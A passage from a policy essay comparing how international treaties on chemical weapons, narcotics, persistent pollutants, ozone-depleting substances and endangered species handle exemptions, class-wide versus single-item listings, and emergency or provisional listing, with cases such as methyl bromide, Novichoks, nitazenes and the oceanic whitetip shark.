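- One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Other approved sites may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals.
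- Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those three purposes need not declare it.

The vessel limits prevent a government from quickly turning its permitted facility into a weapons factory. The last exemption is the weak point, because 50 grams of an agent as toxic as VX would be about 5,000 lethal doses.

The parties have loosened one of these rules. A government must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, which caused trouble for laboratories that needed tiny samples of saxitoxin to test for shellfish poisoning. Since 1999, a government sending 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes has only had to give notice by the time of transfer.

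### Estimates of medical need

Under the 1961 convention, governments must limit narcotic drugs to medical and scientific purposes. Every year each government estimates how much of each drug it will need the following year and sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board. The Board examines the estimates and sets them itself for any government that sends none. Exporting countries may not knowingly ship a country more than its estimate allows. A government that runs short can send a supplementary estimate at any time.

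Patients in poor countries receive very little of the legal opioid supply. The Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief calculated in 2017 that low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes of the about 299 tonnes of opioids distributed worldwide each year, measured as morphine.

India provides some of the best evidence that drug controls contribute to low medical use of morphine. After parliament passed a strict narcotics law in 1985, hospitals needed several licences for each consignment, and Indian palliative care doctors report that morphine use fell by about 97% over the next 12 years. But India had joined the 1961 convention two decades earlier, so the fall came from a national law that went further than the treaty required. Uganda, under the same treaty, has let specially trained nurses prescribe liquid morphine since 2004.

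When the Board asked governments what limited supply, they most often mentioned poor training of health workers and fear of addiction. Because governments were reporting on themselves, they may have understated the effect of their own rules. The estimates can also hide a shortage and keep supply low. A health ministry that bases next year's estimate on last year's use counts only what hospitals managed to obtain, even if patients needed more.

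### Expiry dates in the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention has two kinds of exemption. For chemicals in Annex A, which it aims to eliminate, a party can sign up in a public register for a "specific exemption". The registration normally expires five years after the listing takes effect, though the conference can extend it by up to five more. Once no party is registered for a use, none can register for it again. For chemicals in Annex B, the convention also allows "acceptable purposes", which have no fixed end date.

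Controlling insects that carry disease has been an acceptable purpose for the insecticide DDT since the convention began. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, counts 13 countries still on the DDT register in its *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025) and urges them to leave it by the end of 2025. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), many countries, particularly in Africa, replied that they still needed DDT against malaria. The conference agreed that its use was justified in a few specific settings and will review the question at its next meeting.

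A government must at least ask again if it wants an exemption to continue past its expiry date. In 2025 South Korea asked for more time to use PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, in fire-fighting foam. Many parties had reservations, but the conference gave it four more years, until June 2030. IPEN had opposed the request, arguing that fluorine-free foams work equally well.

A badly written exemption can spread a chemical instead of containing it. When the parties listed several brominated flame retardants in 2009, they allowed recycling of plastics that contained them and did not require labels on the products. Without labels, a recycler cannot tell exempt plastic from banned plastic. IPEN says that a report to the 2025 conference found large stocks of these products in developing countries, mainly because of exports, and widespread contamination of recycled plastic. The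 contamination included a related flame retardant that had no recycling exemption.

### The exemptions of May 2025

The conference attached exemptions to all three chemicals it listed in 2025. For chlorpyrifos, parties first agreed they did not want a general exemption for farming, then negotiated exemptions for particular combinations of crop and pest. They also exempted its use against locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and termites and borers in building foundations. Some delegates objected that the uses added at the conference had not gone through scientific review. Others cited food security and a lack of alternatives proven in their own conditions.

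The exemptions for medium-chain chlorinated paraffins are much broader. IPEN describes these chemicals as metalworking fluids, plasticisers and additives in plastics, and some uses of each kind are exempt. The exemptions cover flexible PVC in construction outside living spaces, cables, sealants, some metalworking fluids, leather treatment and paint for ammunition. Some defence, space and repair uses can continue until 2041. IPEN wanted no exemptions and argued that Article 4 does not allow an initial exemption to last more than five years. The conference avoided the five-year default by writing later dates into the listing, and it will not review these exemptions until its third meeting from now, probably in 2031.

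Exemptions for the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids are easier to defend. They mainly cover semiconductors for replacement parts and spare parts for vehicles no longer in mass production. Demand for these will fall as owners scrap the old machines, whether or not the conference enforces a deadline.

### Reopening the entry for UV-328

The parties listed UV-328, a plastics additive, in May 2023. The review committee had understood that aircraft manufacturers would switch to alternatives before the listing took effect in February 2025, but the manufacturers did not finish in time. Countries waiting for new aircraft faced receiving planes that contained a banned chemical, and several parties had opted out of the listing.

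Ethiopia, home of Africa's largest airline, asked the 2025 conference to add a five-year exemption for water-seal tape and certain adhesives in aircraft. Nobody had reopened a Stockholm listing in this way before. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many delegates feared that companies would stop giving evidence during reviews if they could ask for exemptions afterwards. IPEN added that the change would penalise firms that had already switched and would imply that no listing was final.

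The conference agreed to the exemption by consensus, with conditions:

- It covers tape, adhesives and coatings in named aircraft systems.
- It allows use but not production, and expires by the end of 2030.
- Parties that rely on it must report every year, where feasible with the quantities used, and the review committee will assess the reports.

A linked decision "strongly urges" parties not to add exemptions this way again, but it does not stop them from trying, and the next industry to miss a deadline can cite the aircraft case. Even so, the exemption was probably better than the alternative, because a party that opts out of the UV-328 listing can keep using the chemical in every product indefinitely, while a party with the exemption can use only small amounts in aircraft for a few years. This argument depends on whether the parties that opted out now accept the listing, which the conference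 did not require.

### Methyl bromide from 2005 to 2025

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting, and exporters use it to fumigate goods. It also damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing it from 2005, and developing countries from 2015, except for "critical uses". According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Methyl Bromide*, a use qualified only if losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and there was no technically and economically feasible alternative. Existing stocks also had to be insufficient.

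Down To Earth (2004) reported that industrialised countries had obtained extensions by arguing that no economically viable substitute existed. For 2005 they submitted more than 140 requests for a total of 18,704 tonnes, and the parties approved 16,050. The approved tonnages in the table come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), except the final figure for 2025, which comes from the parties' decision.

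| Year | Industrialised countries (tonnes) | Of which United States | Developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 8,082 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2010 | 3,867 | 3,235 | Ban not yet in force |
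| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2015 | 412 | 377 | 333 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 | 388 |
| 2017 | 35 | 0 | 255 |
| 2018 | 35 | 0 | 210 |
| 2019 | 34 | 0 | 82 |
| 2020 | 34 | 0 | 55 |
| 2021 | 34 | 0 | 36 |
| 2022 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
| 2023 | 34 | 0 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
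| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | 0 |

Each exemption lasted one year, and a government that wanted another had to justify it again. In the United States, a round of applications, government review and international approval took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. The panel's methyl bromide committee compared each request with the last approved amount and recommended less where it thought alternatives would work. The parties had also agreed that governments with exemptions should avoid increases, research alternatives and publish a plan for ending each use.

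Up to 2013, the parties usually approved 14% to 20% less methyl bromide than governments requested, so most of the decline in approved amounts came from governments asking for less. The European Union stopped asking after 2008. According to the Ozone Secretariat, by 2015 the United States was requesting methyl bromide only for strawberry fields and cured pork, with 3.24 tonnes for the pork. It requested 3.24 tonnes again for 2017 and received no exemption.

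The early figures overstate how much growers needed. Seven of the eight parties with exemptions in 2005 reported using a total of 11,540 tonnes, or 72% of their approved amounts. The later figures may overstate how quickly growers changed their methods, because growers could draw on old stocks. American companies alone held almost 13,000 tonnes in 2004. The panel also warns that developing countries may hold about 1,000 unreported tonnes.

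Strawberry nurseries were the last users. On Prince Edward Island in Canada, the provincial government refused the main chemical alternatives because they might contaminate groundwater, and growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up. Canada reduced its requests in steps and promised to make none for 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), a notice on Farms.com.

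Some use may have continued without approval. Argentina's last exemption was for 2022, but it reported consumption equal to about 32 tonnes for 2025 and had not explained the figure by August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). The figure may be a reporting error. Sri Lanka had a similar excess for 2024 and then showed that the excess was for quarantine, which the protocol does not limit.

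### Default expiry and open-ended permission

Governments may use methyl bromide for quarantine, to kill pests in traded goods. Unlike the exemption for critical uses of the same chemical, the quarantine exemption has no cap, no approval requirement and no end date. TEAP (2026) puts quarantine use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 20% lower than a few years earlier. Critical uses that year came to less than 4 tonnes.

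The United States also treats fumigation of nursery soil as quarantine, which no other party does. According to figures from 2009, American nurseries used as much as 1,476 tonnes this way in a year without asking the other parties, whereas Canada had to justify its few tonnes for strawberry nurseries every year. The panel believes American use has fallen, but it has no accurate figures because nobody has to apply.

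The comparison isn't entirely fair to the quarantine exemption, because importing countries often insist on methyl bromide, as India does for logs, and exporters cannot simply switch. New Zealand nevertheless cut its quarantine use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024 by tightening its safety rules, recapturing the gas and using other treatments, although some of the fumigation moved to India. National rules can therefore reduce use as an expiry date would, but only in the countries that adopt them.

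An open-ended exemption does little damage when the use is small and cannot easily grow. The Montreal Protocol exempts most laboratory uses indefinitely, and Japan's laboratories accounted for only about 8 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2025, weighted by its effect on ozone. An open-ended exemption is more dangerous when it depends on a definition that each government interprets for itself, as the exemption for quarantine does.

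Expiry dates may not end a use on time. Under the Stockholm Convention, parties had to stop using polychlorinated biphenyls, an older group of industrial chemicals, in electrical equipment by 2025. IPEN estimates that only about 30% were on course to meet the deadline, and blames a lack of money and poor records of where the equipment was. Deadlines work better when users have a substitute they can afford, as most methyl bromide users eventually did.

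An exemption is most likely to win agreement without weakening a listing too much when it covers a minor use that a few governments cannot yet give up. The exemptions for aircraft and for spare parts for old vehicles fit that description. The paraffin exemptions do not, because they cover a large share of the ordinary market and some last 16 years. Stockholm listings can pass by a three-fourths vote, so the sponsors had some room to insist on narrower or shorter exemptions, though defenders can argue that governments would then have blocked the listing or opted out of it.

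## Listing whole classes or single items

The number of exemptions a listing needs depends partly on how broadly the parties word it. A single-item entry names one chemical or species, so anyone can check whether it applies, but a manufacturer can often avoid it by changing the product slightly. A class-based entry covers everything that fits a description, such as a chemical family or a biological genus, including variants that nobody has made yet. But it also covers harmless or useful members of the class, and officials have to apply a description instead of looking up a name.

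### Families in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The first entry in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers a family of chemicals that includes the nerve agent sarin. It describes a core structure and states which groups of atoms may vary around it. One of these groups can be any carbon chain or ring of up to ten atoms. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats, explains that listing families lets governments control chemicals with related structures, and so possibly similar effects, without naming each one. Where an entry names two varying groups together, every combination counts as listed "unless explicitly exempted".

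The four entries that governments added in 2019, after the Salisbury poisoning, use both kinds of wording.

| Entry in Schedule 1 | Proposed by | Kind of entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | United States, Canada, Netherlands | Family | Novichoks with one core structure and four varying groups |
| 14 | United States, Canada, Netherlands | Family | Novichoks with a second core structure and four varying groups, including the Salisbury agent |
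| 15 | Russia | Single compound | One Novichok |
| 16 | Russia | Two families | Carbamates |

Kelle estimates that wording like that of entries 13 and 14 covers about 300 billion possible compounds. The OPCW decision that adopted the entries allows up to ten carbon atoms in each of the four varying groups, which gives 879 possible chains. Two of the groups may also be a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The order of the other two does not matter, so together they have 386,760 combinations. Multiplying 880 by 880 by 386,760 gives just under 300 billion. This figure excludes rings and salts, and including them removes any upper limit. Russia's version of the same two families, in the OPCW decision on Russia's own list, covers seven compounds because it allows only one or two carbon atoms in each varying group.

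Russia objected that some compounds in the wider families might not be very poisonous. That may well be true, but the wide wording interfered little with commerce. The OPCW's scientific advisers had found no commercial source or use for any of the Novichok families they reviewed. The US Commerce Department also asked companies how the additions would affect them, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). By the end of 2023, governments had declared 84 newly listed Schedule 1 chemicals, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. Some may be carbamates, but the number suggests that laboratories work with many more variants than a short list would have named.

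Another advantage of family wording for weapons is that it can cover an agent without identifying it. Western governments knew about the Novichoks in the 1990s but kept them out of the original schedules, partly because publishing the structures could have helped others to make them. According to Kelle, the examples in the joint proposal had not appeared in the open literature on Novichoks.

Like any single-item entry, entry 15 does not cover close relatives of the compound it lists. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that a weapons programme could develop such relatives. The agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny four months later shared features with the chemicals in entries 14 and 15 but fell under neither entry.

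### Nitazenes, one at a time

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs has added at least one nitazene opioid to the schedules every year since 2021, when it listed isotonitazene. It added N-desethyl isotonitazene in 2025 and N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in 2026, both slightly altered versions of isotonitazene.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) runs an early-warning system that collects reports of new psychoactive substances, which are drugs of abuse that are not in the UN schedules when they appear. Laboratories first reported the nitazene N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in 2024, and 11 countries had found it by January 2026 (UNODC, *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling*, 2026). International controls on it began on 29 May 2026 (UNODC, *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force*, 2026). By then other variants were circulating. A UNODC table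 of the most widespread new substances of 2024 and 2025 includes at least two more nitazenes that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND) has not listed.

Across all types of drug, the gap between new substances and listings is much wider. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, of which 118 had never appeared before. The commission had controlled 89 in just over a decade. Forensic Magazine's *2026 Data Shows Continuing Diversification of the NPS Market* (2026) puts the total ever reported at 1,525 by August 2026, up from 1,396 ten months earlier in UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025). These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they include substances that disappeared after a few laboratories found them.

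The commission works this way because WHO's experts assess one substance at a time. But they recommended the two nitazenes of 2026 largely because of their similarity to listed opioids, and if similarity is enough to list one variant, it seems it could also justify listing a whole family. A defender of the present method can answer that the experts also had reports of deaths, which cannot exist for a compound nobody has yet sold.

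The 1961 convention already contains some class wording. Its Schedule I automatically covers the salts of every listed drug and, with some exceptions, the esters, ethers and isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement). This wording covers the simplest chemical changes but not the ones that produce new nitazenes.

### National bans on fentanyls and nitazenes

Some governments have gone further than the treaties by controlling a whole class of drugs under national law. The United States put all "fentanyl-related substances" under its strictest controls by a temporary order in February 2018, and Congress made the measure permanent in July 2025. The definition covers compounds that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. China has controlled fentanyls as a class since May 2019.

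Both bans seem to have achieved their immediate purpose. The US Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement encountered unlisted fentanyl variants about 90% less often in 2018 and 2019 than in the two previous years. The American and Chinese bans overlapped, and traffickers were already turning to ordinary fentanyl, so neither ban accounts for the whole decline. American officials also reported that Chinese sellers largely stopped mailing finished fentanyls to the United States.

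Total supply did not fall, because Chinese companies sold ingredients to manufacturers in Mexico instead. American deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Controlling a drug's variants does little when traffickers can still supply the original, and most of these deaths involved ordinary fentanyl, which has been under international control since 1964.

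Researchers objected to the American ban on fentanyl-related substances because it puts untested compounds in the same category as heroin. A chemist looking for a safer painkiller or an overdose antidote needs a special registration and secure storage to work with them. Opponents pointed to preliminary government tests in which some members of the class had little or no opioid effect and at least one appeared to block opioids, as the antidote naloxone does. Congress eased some registration rules in 2025 but did not create a quick way to remove harmless members from the ban, which the Biden administration had proposed in 2021.

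China extended its controls on whole classes of drugs to nitazenes in July 2025. According to UNODC, laboratories then reported more orphines, a structurally different group of opioids. Cychlorphine, the most commonly reported orphine, suppresses breathing in mice at lower doses than fentanyl. UNODC infers that the market is shifting. The timing is consistent with this, but orphines were not new, since the commission had listed one, brorphine, in 2022.

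If the inference is right, a class ban forces manufacturers to move to another family, which is probably harder than altering a compound they already make. The European Union offered some support for this in March 2026, when it told the commission that controls on ingredients for amphetamine-type stimulants had forced criminals to spend two years finding alternatives, according to CND Blog's *Plenary*. The commission had listed 16 closely related ingredients together in 2024.

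### Fluorinated chemicals and "related compounds"

The parties to the Stockholm Convention have moved towards wider entries for fluorinated chemicals, which contain chains of carbon and fluorine that hardly break down. In 2009 they listed PFOS, which has eight carbon atoms, along with its salts and the chemical that companies use to make it. Some companies replaced PFOS with PFHxS, a related chemical with six carbon atoms, which the parties did not list until 2022.

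The conference took another family, the perfluorocarboxylic acids, in stages. In 2019 it listed PFOA, which has eight carbon atoms, and in 2025 it listed the members with 9 to 21. A manufacturer can therefore no longer avoid the listings by lengthening the chain slightly, but could still do so by shortening it, because members with seven or fewer carbon atoms remain outside the convention.

The PFOA entry also covers "related compounds", meaning any substance that degrades to PFOA. Without this phrase, companies could have sold coatings and foams that contain little PFOA but release it over time. The parties excluded several groups by name, including some very long fluoropolymers, and the review committee drew up an indicative list of the substances covered.

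This wording is harder to enforce than a chain length, because a customs officer cannot see whether a coating will break down. The European Union therefore set concentration limits that a laboratory can check. A product may contain unintentional traces of up to 0.025 milligrams of PFOA and 1 milligram of related compounds per kilogram.

### Look-alike species

CITES allows the parties to list a species that is not itself at risk from trade if listing it is necessary to control trade in one that is. Under the listing criteria, a species qualifies if enforcement officers are unlikely to be able to tell its products from those of a listed species. For example, the 2022 proposal on requiem sharks named 19 species on conservation grounds and added the rest of the family, about 35 more, because their fins and meat look much like those of the 19.

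The 2025 eel proposal, which the parties rejected by a wide margin, relied on this look-alike rule to cover the whole genus. Young eels look so alike that a smuggler can declare European eels as American eels, which need no CITES permit.

Opponents said that rapid DNA tests make such a listing unnecessary, but that depends on who has the tests, because the criterion concerns whether officers at the border can tell the species apart. A test kit in a Japanese laboratory does not help an inspector at an African airport. If kits become cheap and common, however, the case for look-alike listings will weaken, and governments could pay for kits instead of asking fishers of healthy species to carry permits.

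Whole-genus listing can also burden people with little connection to the original problem. In 2016 the parties listed the rosewoods, a genus of about 300 tree species, because officers could not reliably distinguish the sawn timber of threatened species from that of other species. From January 2017, companies needed permits to export guitars with even small rosewood parts. In 2019 the parties exempted finished instruments, except those made from Brazilian rosewood, which stayed under the stricter rules of Appendix I.

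### When a class entry works

A class entry needs a boundary that someone can test. Chemical structure is a good one because two chemists examining the same molecule should reach the same answer. Singapore told the Commission on Narcotic Drugs that since 2024 it had controlled new substances by their capacity to produce a psychoactive effect instead of by their structure. A chemical change can get around that rule only if it also removes the effect. But an effect is harder to test than a structure. A prosecutor may have to prove the effect of a substance nobody has studied, whereas under a structural rule a laboratory report is enough.

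When the parties list a whole class, they also need a way to exempt its useful members, preferably while drafting the entry. Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts an insecticide, fonofos, from a broad family of phosphorus compounds. The 1961 drug convention excludes dextromethorphan, a common cough medicine that is the mirror image of a listed opioid. CITES covers every parrot except the budgerigar, the cockatiel and two other common cage birds. Exempting something later takes another decision by the parties, as it did for guitars.

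The hardest condition to meet when listing a whole class is that border officials must be able to recognise its members. They often identify chemicals by registry number, but most chemicals in a class have none. The OPCW's scientific advisers have said that these numbers alone are not enough to determine whether a chemical is on the schedules.

The 2024 version of the OPCW's public database named 35,942 scheduled chemicals, a tiny fraction of those the family entries cover. OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022) had up to 35,849, and the increase of 93 matches the number that governments newly declared between the two versions. An official who searches for an undeclared variant may therefore find nothing even though the schedules cover it.

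Kelle notes that a chemist can compare a molecule with the treaty's description fairly easily, but that most officials who apply the lists are not chemists. *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a proposal for software that would let these officials enter a chemical and learn whether it belongs to a controlled family, but says no single tool could yet do this. Such software would help when a shipment's papers name the chemical correctly, but if the label is false, an inspector still needs a sample and a laboratory that can identify a compound it may never have seen.

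## Emergency listing and how long listing takes

A class-based entry reduces the need for fast listing because it already covers variants that nobody has made yet. If a list names items individually, each new item stays outside the treaty's controls until the listing procedure ends. The procedure took about seven months after the expert review for two nitazene opioids, but chrysotile asbestos is still unlisted after 20 years.

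### Elapsed time under the ordinary procedures

The table covers cases from the earlier sections and adds mephedrone, a stimulant that Britain proposed for control in 2014.

| Item | Start | Binding from | Elapsed time | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nitazenes (1961 drug convention) | WHO review, October 2025 | 29 May 2026 | About 7 months | Waiting for the commission's March session |
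| Oceanic whitetip shark, move to CITES Appendix I | Deadline for proposals, June 2025 | March 2026, on the standard timetable | About 8 months | The 150 days' notice before the meeting |
| MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid (1971 drug convention) | WHO review, October 2025 | 25 November 2026 | About 13 months | The 180-day waiting period |
| Mephedrone (1971 drug convention) | Notification, 23 January 2014 | September 2015 at the earliest | At least 594 days | Nine months between WHO's review and the vote |
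| Novichok families (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Proposal, 16 October 2018 | 7 June 2020 | 600 days | 232 days between Russia's objection and the conference |
| Chlorpyrifos (Stockholm Convention) | Screening, January 2022 | May 2026 at the earliest | At least 52 months | 32 months of expert review |
| Oceanic whitetip shark, first listing in CITES Appendix II | First vote, March 2010 | September 2014 | Four and a half years | Three years between a lost vote and the next meeting |
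| Chrysotile asbestos (Rotterdam Convention) | First conference debate, October 2006 | Not listed | 20 years so far | Lack of consensus |

The starting points differ, so these are rough comparisons. They make the drug treaties look faster than they are, because years can pass before WHO takes up a substance. UNODC dates the first report of N-desethyl etonitazene, one of the two nitazenes, to 2021 and the first report of MDMB-FUBINACA to 2015. Some of that wait was reasonable, since the experts cannot review every substance that appears once or twice. Laboratories reported MDMB-FUBINACA only 5 times in 2023, then 18 times in 2024.

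The evidence stage took longest only for chlorpyrifos. More often, the evidence was ready but the decision had to wait for a meeting. WHO's experts reviewed mephedrone in June 2014, but the Commission on Narcotic Drugs did not vote until 13 March 2015, according to the UK government's *UK secures UN ban on ‘legal high’ mephedrone* (2015).

Sending out the result can also take months, and a decision under the 1961 convention does not bind a country until the UN Secretary-General's notice arrives. UNODC's *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025) records that the commission voted on four other nitazenes in the week of 10 March 2025 and that the notice went out on 9 June. In 2026 the same step took about 11 weeks. Sending the notice requires no new evidence or vote, so the UN could shorten this stage without changing the treaty. The Stockholm Convention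 has a similar delay. Its conference listed the plastics additive UV-328 in May 2023, and the one-year opt-out period ended in February 2025, so the official notice must have gone out about nine months after the decision.

### Provisional control of drugs

Both drug conventions let governments act before WHO has finished its review. UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) explains that under the 1961 convention, the commission may order all parties to apply Schedule I controls to a substance until it makes its final decision. The 1971 convention gives the commission no such power. It only requires the parties to "examine" the possibility of provisional controls, and each government then decides for itself.

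Governments had hardly used either power by mid-2014. Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma (2014), in *Scheduling in the international drug control system*, describe only one earlier case in which governments seriously considered provisional control, that of the painkiller pentazocine in 1981. They decided against it, and the commission scheduled the drug in the ordinary way three years later.

Britain asked for provisional control of mephedrone in January 2014 and linked the drug to 60 deaths in the UK between 2009 and 2014. Because mephedrone fell under the 1971 convention, other governments were free to ignore the request. India placed the drug under national control only in February 2015, a month before the commission listed it by 47 votes to none with one abstention, according to CND Blog's *CND Day 1* (2015). Britain's request may have brought WHO's review forward, but it did not lead to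 common controls across countries in the meantime.

A decade later the power was still mostly theoretical. In CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), notes taken by observers, a speaker who was apparently an American official called ordinary scheduling reactive and said provisional control was worth exploring for new synthetic drugs. Even the stronger 1961 power would not remove the main cause of delay, which is the wait for the commission to meet and give the order.

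Hallam and colleagues, who work with groups that campaign for drug policy reform, object that provisional control takes effect before any scientific review. China's March 2014 proposal to place ketamine in Schedule I of the 1971 convention, the strictest category, supports their concern. WHO's experts had found medical use of the anaesthetic in 70 of the 74 countries that answered a survey. If governments had applied Schedule I controls on receiving the proposal, surgeons in poor countries could have lost an anaesthetic for which they often have no substitute. WHO again advised against listing, and China first lowered its request to Schedule IV and then agreed to postpone it.

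The 1961 power also has no time limit. A provisional order would last until the commission decided, and the commission needs WHO's recommendation to list a drug. Hallam and colleagues report that a lack of money once forced the expert committee to postpone its regular meetings for six years. A provisional order made at the start of that period could have stayed in force throughout without anyone testing the evidence.

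### Voting by post under CITES

The whitetip's first listing shows the cost of losing a vote at a treaty whose parties meet about every three years. The drafters of CITES provided a way to act between meetings. Under Article XV of CITES (1973), any party may propose a change to Appendix I or II at any time. The procedure then runs by correspondence:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal and its own recommendations to all parties. For marine species, it first consults the bodies that manage them.
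2. The parties have 60 days to send comments and data, which the secretariat circulates.
3. If no party objects within the next 30 days, the change takes effect 90 days later.
4. If any party objects, the secretariat holds a postal vote. At least half of all parties must reply within 60 days, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must be in favour. The change takes effect 90 days after the secretariat announces the result.

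These periods add up to 180 days for an unopposed change and 240 for a contested one, not counting the secretariat's own work. A contested listing by post is therefore hardly faster than one at a meeting, but a government can start it at once instead of waiting for the next meeting, which might be two years away.

The rule on replies makes a contested postal vote difficult to win. At least 93 of the 185 parties must reply within two months, or the proposal goes to the next meeting. At the Samarkand meeting in 2025, where delegates voted in person, 138 parties voted or abstained on the whitetip and 117 on Namibia's ivory. An opponent of a postal proposal may do better by not replying than by voting no, because a no vote or an abstention counts towards the 93.

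A postal listing has the same legal force as any other. It does not expire, and a party that opposes it can enter a reservation. The procedure needs no separate safeguard against haste, because every party has time to see the evidence and object.

### Appendix III, which one country can use alone

A single party can add a species to Appendix III of CITES without a vote if it already regulates the species at home and needs other countries' help to control the trade. The European Union used this power for *Papilio phorbanta*, a swallowtail butterfly that lives on the French island of Réunion. The listing took effect on 21 May 2023, 90 days after the notice.

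A single country can list a species quickly because the listing requires little of other countries. Exports from the listing country need a permit from that country. Other countries need only certify where their specimens came from, and any party can enter a reservation. The listing country can withdraw the listing at any time.

This arrangement suits a rare butterfly found on one island, but it would have done little for the oceanic whitetip shark. One country could have listed the shark and controlled its own exports while foreign fleets kept fishing the same population at sea and sold their catch with certificates of origin.

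### Health recommendations that lapse

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, give WHO's Director-General more freedom to act quickly but limit how long the measures last. After hearing a committee of experts, the Director-General can declare an international health emergency without the approval of a conference of states, and can then issue temporary recommendations on matters such as vaccination or travel. An emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

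The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. They may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. They are also not binding, which makes governments more willing to leave the decision to one person.

In practice, renewal can become routine. WHO first issued temporary recommendations on polio in May 2014 and was still renewing them in 2025. Its committee reaffirmed the emergency at each review, which is hard to reconcile with the limit of two assemblies. Because the recommendations were short-term, experts did at least have to review current figures every few months, which neither drug convention requires even for permanent listings.

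### The yearly anti-doping list

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, avoids the need for an emergency procedure by revising its list of prohibited substances every year. It publishes the new list by 1 October, and the list applies from 1 January. WADA can add a substance that meets two of three criteria: it may enhance performance, it may endanger health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. Athletes cannot challenge the decision that a substance meets the criteria.

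The list is also an annex to a 2005 UNESCO convention. Governments have 45 days to object to a change, and it stands unless two-thirds of them do. It then binds them after another 45 days, except for any government that has refused it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a single objection sends a change to the conference.

The broadest entry on the World Anti-Doping Agency's Prohibited List bans any drug that the other entries do not cover and that no government health authority has approved for human treatment. A chemically altered version of a banned steroid is still banned, because it has no approval either. The rule works in sport because athletes have little legitimate need for unapproved drugs, but a similar entry in a drug treaty would cover most of the compounds in a pharmaceutical laboratory.

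Three months' notice can still be too short. WADA banned the heart drug meldonium from 1 January 2016, and more than 100 athletes tested positive in the following months. Some said they had stopped taking it before the ban, and the drug can stay in the body for months. WADA had to issue guidance that April on how to treat low concentrations. A longer interval, or a temporary threshold published with the ban, would have prevented many of these disputes.

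### Temporary scheduling in the United States

American law lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) place a drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The 1971 convention gives the commission no comparable power. The DEA must give 30 days' notice and consider the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. For permanent scheduling, it must consider five more factors, including the scientific evidence on how the drug acts, and obtain an evaluation from the health department.

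A temporary order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year if it has begun the permanent procedure. The American speaker in 2024 said that such measures have to be temporary because the courts require fair treatment and due process. British ministers have had a similar power since 2011, but their orders last at most 12 months while an independent council reviews the drug.

The notice period can work as a safeguard. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily schedule two compounds in kratom, a South-East Asian plant that some people take for pain. Users and members of Congress protested, and the agency withdrew the notice in October.

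The expiry date did less to limit controls on fentanyl-related substances as a class. The 2018 order was due to end in February 2020, but Congress extended it through a series of short-term laws until it made the controls permanent. Thousands of possible compounds therefore spent more than seven years under a measure designed to last three at most. Legislators understandably kept voting for extensions because none wanted to be responsible for legalising a variant of fentanyl by letting the order lapse.

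### What happens when nobody confirms the measure

| Route | Who can trigger it | Evidence needed | Duration | If nobody confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 convention, provisional control | The commission, after a notification | The information available before WHO's review | Until the commission's final decision | It continues, with no end date |
| 1971 convention, provisional control | Each government, for itself | Signs that the drug belongs in Schedule I or II | Each government decides | No common control ever existed |
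| CITES postal procedure | Any party, with the others' silence or a two-thirds vote | The usual listing criteria | Permanent | The proposal goes to the next meeting |
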